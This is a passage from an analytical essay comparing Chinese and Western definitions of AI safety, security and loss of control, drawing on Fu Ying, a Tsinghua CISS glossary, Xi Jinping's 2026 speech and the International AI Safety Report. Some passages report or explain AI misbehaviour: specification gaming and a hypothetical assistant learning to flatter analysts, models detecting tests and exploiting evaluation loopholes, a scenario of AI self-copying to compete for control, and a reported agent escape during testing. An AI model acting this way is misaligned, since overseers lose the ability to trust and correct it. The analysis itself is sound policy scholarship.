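People could lose control even of an AI system with no ambitions of its own if they delegated decisions to it and could not understand how it reached them. For example, officials might receive good recommendations from a system for years and gradually stop checking them. If it then gave a bad one, they would be unable to follow its reasoning and out of the habit of overruling it. This danger differs from that of machines gaining the advantage in a conflict between states, and Fu does not connect the two.

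The political argument in the essay is more clearly her own. She writes that neither China nor the United States can monopolise technological progress, and that humanity will suffer if they fail to cooperate. She criticises the book for relying on Western thought and history, giving little attention to how AI affects societies outside Europe and America, and raising more questions than it answers. She wanted deeper analysis and more concrete solutions, though her own remark about controlling the machines has the same shortcoming. She does not object to the book's account of opacity or delegation, which is weak evidence that she agrees with it.

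### The CISS definition

Li Qiang, a military-law scholar, wrote the entry on loss of control (失控) in the glossary that Tsinghua CISS dates to 28 December 2025. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so Li began with the meaning of control, which requires people to assess something accurately and adjust what it does. Loss of control then has two dimensions. One is that the system no longer follows set rules or human intentions, and the other is that people can no longer operate and manage it. Li defines an AI system as out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

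Either condition is enough for a system to count as out of control. A trading program that nobody can interrupt is out of control even while it makes money as planned, and so is a system whose recommendations officials can no longer question. The condition about objectives is very broad because Li sets no minimum level of severity. Under it, the reconnaissance system with contaminated data in Fu's 2020 essay would count as out of control as well as technically defective.

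Li's examples widen the term further. In one, an AI agent departs from its planned behaviour because its programmed goal was wrong, its resource management failed or it drifted as it evolved. In another, which Li takes from the Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The four-part grouping would class this as misuse, since the system may be doing exactly what its user asks and the loss of control is over dangerous knowledge. The same framework describes a scenario closer to Fu's winning machines, in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control, but Li's definition doesn't require any of these developments.

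Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" of a particular act requires proof that the state directly ordered it. By analogy, a company that trains an AI agent and plans its work could have overall control of the agent without having effective control of a purchase the agent makes on its own.

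Li mentions relations between states only among the remedies, not in the definition. These remedies include common principles for trustworthy AI and an international consensus on preventing loss of control. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, likewise lists loss of control over advanced systems as a technical risk that both countries share. Li and Sun treat cooperation as a response to a technical problem, whereas Fu argues that a lack of cooperation makes the problem more likely.

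### Xi Jinping's statement of July 2026

President Xi Jinping used the same Chinese word, 失控, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that "measures to forestall loss of control" had to keep improving because AI was advancing so fast. He did not define the term. Earlier in the speech, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control.

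Xi then objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but in Paris Fu had also discussed human control together with American restrictions on China. Xi called for international consensus as well. Unlike Fu, he did not say that human control depends on cooperation between China and the United States, and he did not speak of machines winning.

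*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, presents Xi's sentence as a warning that AI could escape human control. Xi actually called for precautions, but the inference is reasonable because precautions would be unnecessary if AI could not escape control.

Nothing in these texts shows that Fu influenced the speech, and similar official language was already in use. China's science ministry published ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Premier Li Qiang, who is not the author of the glossary entry, said much the same in July 2025, and the September 2025 framework called for preventing any loss of control that could threaten human survival. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote about an earlier speech by Xi and said that the experts behind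 CnAISDA "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking. Those experts include Fu, but also Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the advisory body that issued the 2021 norms.

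## How does her framing compare with Western AI safety vocabulary?

Western researchers usually sort AI risks by whether somebody meant the harm or by how it comes about, whereas Fu sorts them by the stage at which they arise. She also treats bad relations between governments as a separate concern. Her categories don't exactly match either of two recent Western schemes, one of which separates safety sharply from security while the other puts nearly everything under "safety".

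### Intent as the dividing line

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), by Lin, Sun and Shroff, three computer scientists at Ohio State University, sharply separates safety from security, along much the same line as the engineers' standards. It defines safety as an AI system's ability to avoid unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operation.

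They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number computed from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and notices if the results differ. This doesn't work against an intelligent enemy, Eve, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Noise and deliberate tampering therefore need different defences, even though they may do the same damage to the message.

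To meet Fu's 2020 rules for military data, an army needs defences against both mistakes and sabotage. Checking labels for accuracy catches careless mistakes, but a saboteur can choose false examples that pass the check, so the army must also control who can alter its data.

Lin and colleagues include biased systems and misaligned objectives under safety, so technical failure and loss of control both belong there. Misuse is harder to place. They treat it as a security problem when an attacker tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, but they formally define security as protecting the AI system itself. A terrorist who downloads an open model has not attacked anyone's system, even if he removes the safeguards from his own copy. Nor is this a safety problem by their definition, because the harm is deliberate. Bengio worried about this case in his exchange with Fu about open-source AI.

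Military escalation fits the two definitions even less well. Both describe properties of an AI system, whereas escalation happens between governments, and a weapon that works as intended can cause it. Calling it a safety problem because neither side wanted a wider war would leave out that the two sides are adversaries and may have acted deliberately at every step.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

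Bengio's own scheme is broader. The second edition of his report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keeps three categories of risk:

- malicious use, which covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
- malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and loss of control;
- systemic risks from widespread use, which cover jobs and people's ability to make their own choices.

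Misuse and loss of control clearly fit here. Technical failure belongs under malfunctions, although the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer addresses bias, which the 2025 edition covered and Fu emphasised in 2020. No chapter is about military use or conflict between states, though state-associated hackers appear under cyberattacks.

Geopolitical interference has no category either. The nearest equivalent is in the discussion of managing risk, where Bengio and colleagues say that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed first. They treat this pressure as an obstacle to dealing with risks. Fu describes hostility between China and the United States in a similar way, but she calls it a level of safety concern.

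| Fu's subject | Lin and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Safety | Malfunction, but bias is outside the 2026 focus |
| Misuse | Security if someone attacks the system; otherwise unclear | Malicious use |
| Military escalation | No clear place | No category |
| Loss of control | Safety | Malfunction |
| Geopolitical interference | No place | An obstacle to managing risk |

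Other Western schemes cover relations between states. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a category for geopolitical risk and treats intent as one dimension among several.

### The contaminated data under each scheme

In Fu's example, a country tampers with the data behind another's reconnaissance system, and commanders move troops because of a false report. Lin and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which an AI system that misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image has a safety problem, while an attacker who poisons the training data to skew diagnoses creates a security problem. They also recognise that one kind of problem can cause the other, as when a hacker takes over a car and it crashes. Fu's example is likewise a security breach that leads to a safety failure.

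If a careless labeller had caused the error instead of a saboteur, it would be only a safety failure, so the commander cannot classify the error without knowing its cause. Xiao Qian, writing in Tsinghua CISS's June 2026 collection, expects governments to find it harder to distinguish malfunction, unintended escalation and deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. Intent is a good basis for choosing defences in advance, but a poor guide to action during a crisis because it may not be known.

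Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, rely less on motive to distinguish safety from security. They use "safety" for the consequences of AI failures and "security" for the protection of particular parts of a system. The false report would then be a safety matter and the condition of the training data a security matter, probably regardless of who had damaged the data.

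The *International AI Safety Report* covers general-purpose AI, so its scope excludes Fu's example, a reconnaissance system that only recognises military objects. Under the report's categories, the tampering would fit malicious use as awkwardly as it fits "misuse", and the system's false report would be a malfunction. The commanders' trust in that false report resembles "automation bias", the tendency to accept a system's outputs without enough scrutiny, which Bengio and colleagues discuss as a systemic risk. No category covers the troop movements or the neighbouring state's response, which are the reasons the example matters.

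### Western usage is not uniform

Lin and colleagues wrote their paper partly because other researchers use "AI safety" so broadly. They point out that the 2025 edition of Bengio's report defined safety to include preventing people from using AI for "nefarious purposes". They trace the broad meaning to debates from the mid-2000s about machines far more intelligent than people, in which "safety" meant protecting humanity from powerful AI, with attackers a minor theme.

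Even Bengio doesn't always use "safety" in his report's broad sense. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that, in his exchange with Fu in Paris, he conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot problems with the Chinese model DeepSeek than with ChatGPT. He apparently used "safety" there to mean finding faults, without including the misuse that worried him.

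In the same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American advocacy group, describes the new focus as harms with an identifiable culprit, such as fraud, hacking, the sexual abuse of children and attacks with biological weapons. The institute ruled out work on bias and free speech. The group thought the change came about because governments increasingly regarded technology as a form of national power and because some people had come to associate "AI safety" with politically divisive ideas such as emotional harm.

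The group objected that AI systems could also fail in power grids, financial markets or battle without anyone attacking them. It compared a focus on misuse alone to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. But the British institute still did some work on the wider subject under its new name, providing staff for the secretariat of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which has a chapter on loss of control.

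American usage is just as mixed. CNAS (2024), a Washington national security think tank, lists loss of control among "technical safety challenges". Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security in June 2026. Fu moved between the two words in English between 2019 and 2025, which would not have been unusual in London or Washington.

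### Goals that nobody chose

Alignment researchers study one way people could lose control of AI without a saboteur, a careless labeller or a rival government. To build a modern AI model, developers choose something they can measure, and training adjusts the strength of the connections in a neural network to improve the model's performance on it. Developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line. They can see the score but understand little of how the model achieves it.

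Training a model to score well on a measure can go wrong in two ways. The measure may be a poor substitute for what the developers want, so the model learns to raise its score in ways they would reject. This is called "specification gaming", and CNAS lists it beside alignment. Or the measure may be sound, but several goals would earn the same score during training, and the model may learn one that makes it behave differently later.

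Suppose an army trains an AI assistant to write intelligence summaries and rewards it when experienced analysts approve them. If the analysts sometimes approve mistaken summaries, the assistant can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. If the analysts are right in every training case, accuracy and agreement earn the same reward, so nobody can tell from the score which one the assistant has learned to pursue. The difference may appear only when the analysts make a mistake in a crisis.

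Tests may not reveal the problem beforehand. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than a year earlier.

Outside the joint scientific statements she signed, Fu comes closest to discussing misalignment in her half of the essay by Fu and Allen. She asks for accurate labelling "to avoid generating the wrong models". She is worried there about a system with a false picture of the world, whereas a misaligned system might have an accurate picture and still pursue a goal its developers never wanted. She also says that AI cannot accurately reflect human values, which describes something the machine lacks rather than a different goal it acquired in training.

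Fu's remedies would not solve this problem, even if the assistant's training data were perfectly labelled and its commander fully in charge. The glossary from her centre, Tsinghua CISS, comes somewhat closer. Li Qiang's entry on loss of control includes a mismatch in the objective function, the formula that a system tries to maximise, and lists "value alignment" among the remedies. A badly chosen formula corresponds to specification gaming, but Li does not describe a model that learns the wrong goal from a good formula.

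### Does 安全 include political control?

Comparing Fu's categories with Western ones assumes that 安全 and "safety" refer to roughly the same concerns. Alex Colville of the China Media Project doubts that this is true of Chinese policy. His main evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write sample questions, in which advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power.

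Colville also asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised government policy instead, while the third recommended some but also promoted the government's work. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards. Colville therefore thinks Western observers were too quick to treat the pledge as a sign of shared concerns.

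Colville criticises Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, among other observers. By Colville's summary, Sheehan argues that the ambiguous term 人工智能安全 in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns, especially existential risks.

The two arguments are compatible, because a term can gain a meaning without losing an older one. Colville has good evidence of what regulators test before a chatbot reaches the Chinese public, but it is weak evidence of how seriously Chinese scientists or officials take loss of control. He accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards. Sheehan's argument has since become stronger, because both the government's September 2025 framework and Xi's speech of July 2026 mention loss of control, though neither is evidence that the political tests have ended.

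Fu's texts support Sheehan's reading. In her Paris remarks, published by Tsinghua CISS, she discusses AI安全 together with artificial general intelligence, the Bletchley Declaration and Bengio's report. She doesn't mention political content there or in the 2020 essay. However, she was addressing foreign audiences, and a former diplomat had little reason to raise censorship with them. The internet regulation she named as a basis for China's AI rules also includes extensive control of content, though she did not say so. Her usage is good evidence that 安全 can have the international meaning, but it does little to rule out the political one.

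### Comparing definitions without merging them

The Brookings and CISS teams found early in their talks that the lack of shared definitions kept them from understanding each other precisely, as Brookings (2025) explained at a public event. They worked with separate definitions instead of trying to agree on one set. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published for six terms, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. A year later, the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, as Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records.

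The American and Chinese experts published separate documents, though China Daily calls the result a "shared glossary". Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who took part, told the newspaper that the point was "understanding why we define things differently".

The American and Chinese entries on autonomous weapons differ. Brookings uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) quotes a government paper that separates "acceptable" from "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. An unacceptable one must be lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people can predict. A missile with an off switch could therefore be autonomous under the American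 definition without being unacceptable under the Chinese one, so two negotiators could both support a ban on "autonomous weapons" but have very different weapons in mind.

The definitions of loss of control also set different thresholds. Under Li's, control is lost if a system departs from human aims or if people cannot oversee it. Brookings requires that people be unable to direct or oversee the system, and names misalignment and deception as possible causes. Bengio and colleagues set the highest threshold, a system outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining control. Based on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this.

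Xiao describes a later incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People contained it with the help of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the agent was acting against its developers' wishes, the incident fits Li's definition of loss of control and, while it lasted, probably the American one. It was not a loss of control in Bengio's sense if people had a clear way to stop the agent.

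Brookings also defines terms for the military dangers that the two safety schemes omit. "Unintentional escalation" is an increase in military activity that crosses a threshold another participant considers significant, without the responsible state intending or expecting it to. Another entry describes an AI-related military crisis in which governments cannot confidently tell whether the other side's escalation is deliberate. Both could apply to Fu's reconnaissance example. Western experts have words for her main concern of 2020, but these come more from strategic studies than from AI safety.

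Better glossaries may not remove the political reasons for defining risks differently. The CISS fellow Dong argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. American talk of existential risk from "frontier models", for example, presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong applies the same analysis to China, whose description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Fu gave a simpler account in Paris, saying that scientists broadly agreed about the risks and that politics kept their countries from cooperating.

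### Western categories in a Chinese proposal

In September 2026, Xiao proposed using the *International AI Safety Report*'s categories to organise the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had agreed to start in May. The two governments had not held official talks on AI since May 2024. Xiao wanted a more structured discussion of shared risks and acknowledged that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda.

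Xiao narrowed one category to "misuse by nonstate actors", whereas Bengio and his colleagues cover malicious use by anyone, including groups linked to states. Terrorists and fraudsters are easier for the two governments to discuss than their own hackers. But Xiao also addressed state behaviour by suggesting that certain kinds of critical infrastructure be protected and that voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities be drawn up.

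Xiao proposed a joint technical working group on malfunctions that could compare testing methods and rules for reporting incidents. She thought systemic risks might be the easiest subject politically, because both countries worry about children's use of AI and AI's effects on employment.

Xiao discusses military escalation only after the three categories. She warns that one country could mistake another's technical failure for an attack and retaliate before anyone establishes the cause. She proposes emergency contact points between government agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis communication system.

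Xiao also raises Fu's concern about geopolitical interference, but treats limiting it as a condition for successful talks. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting, and to stop presenting every development in AI as part of their rivalry.
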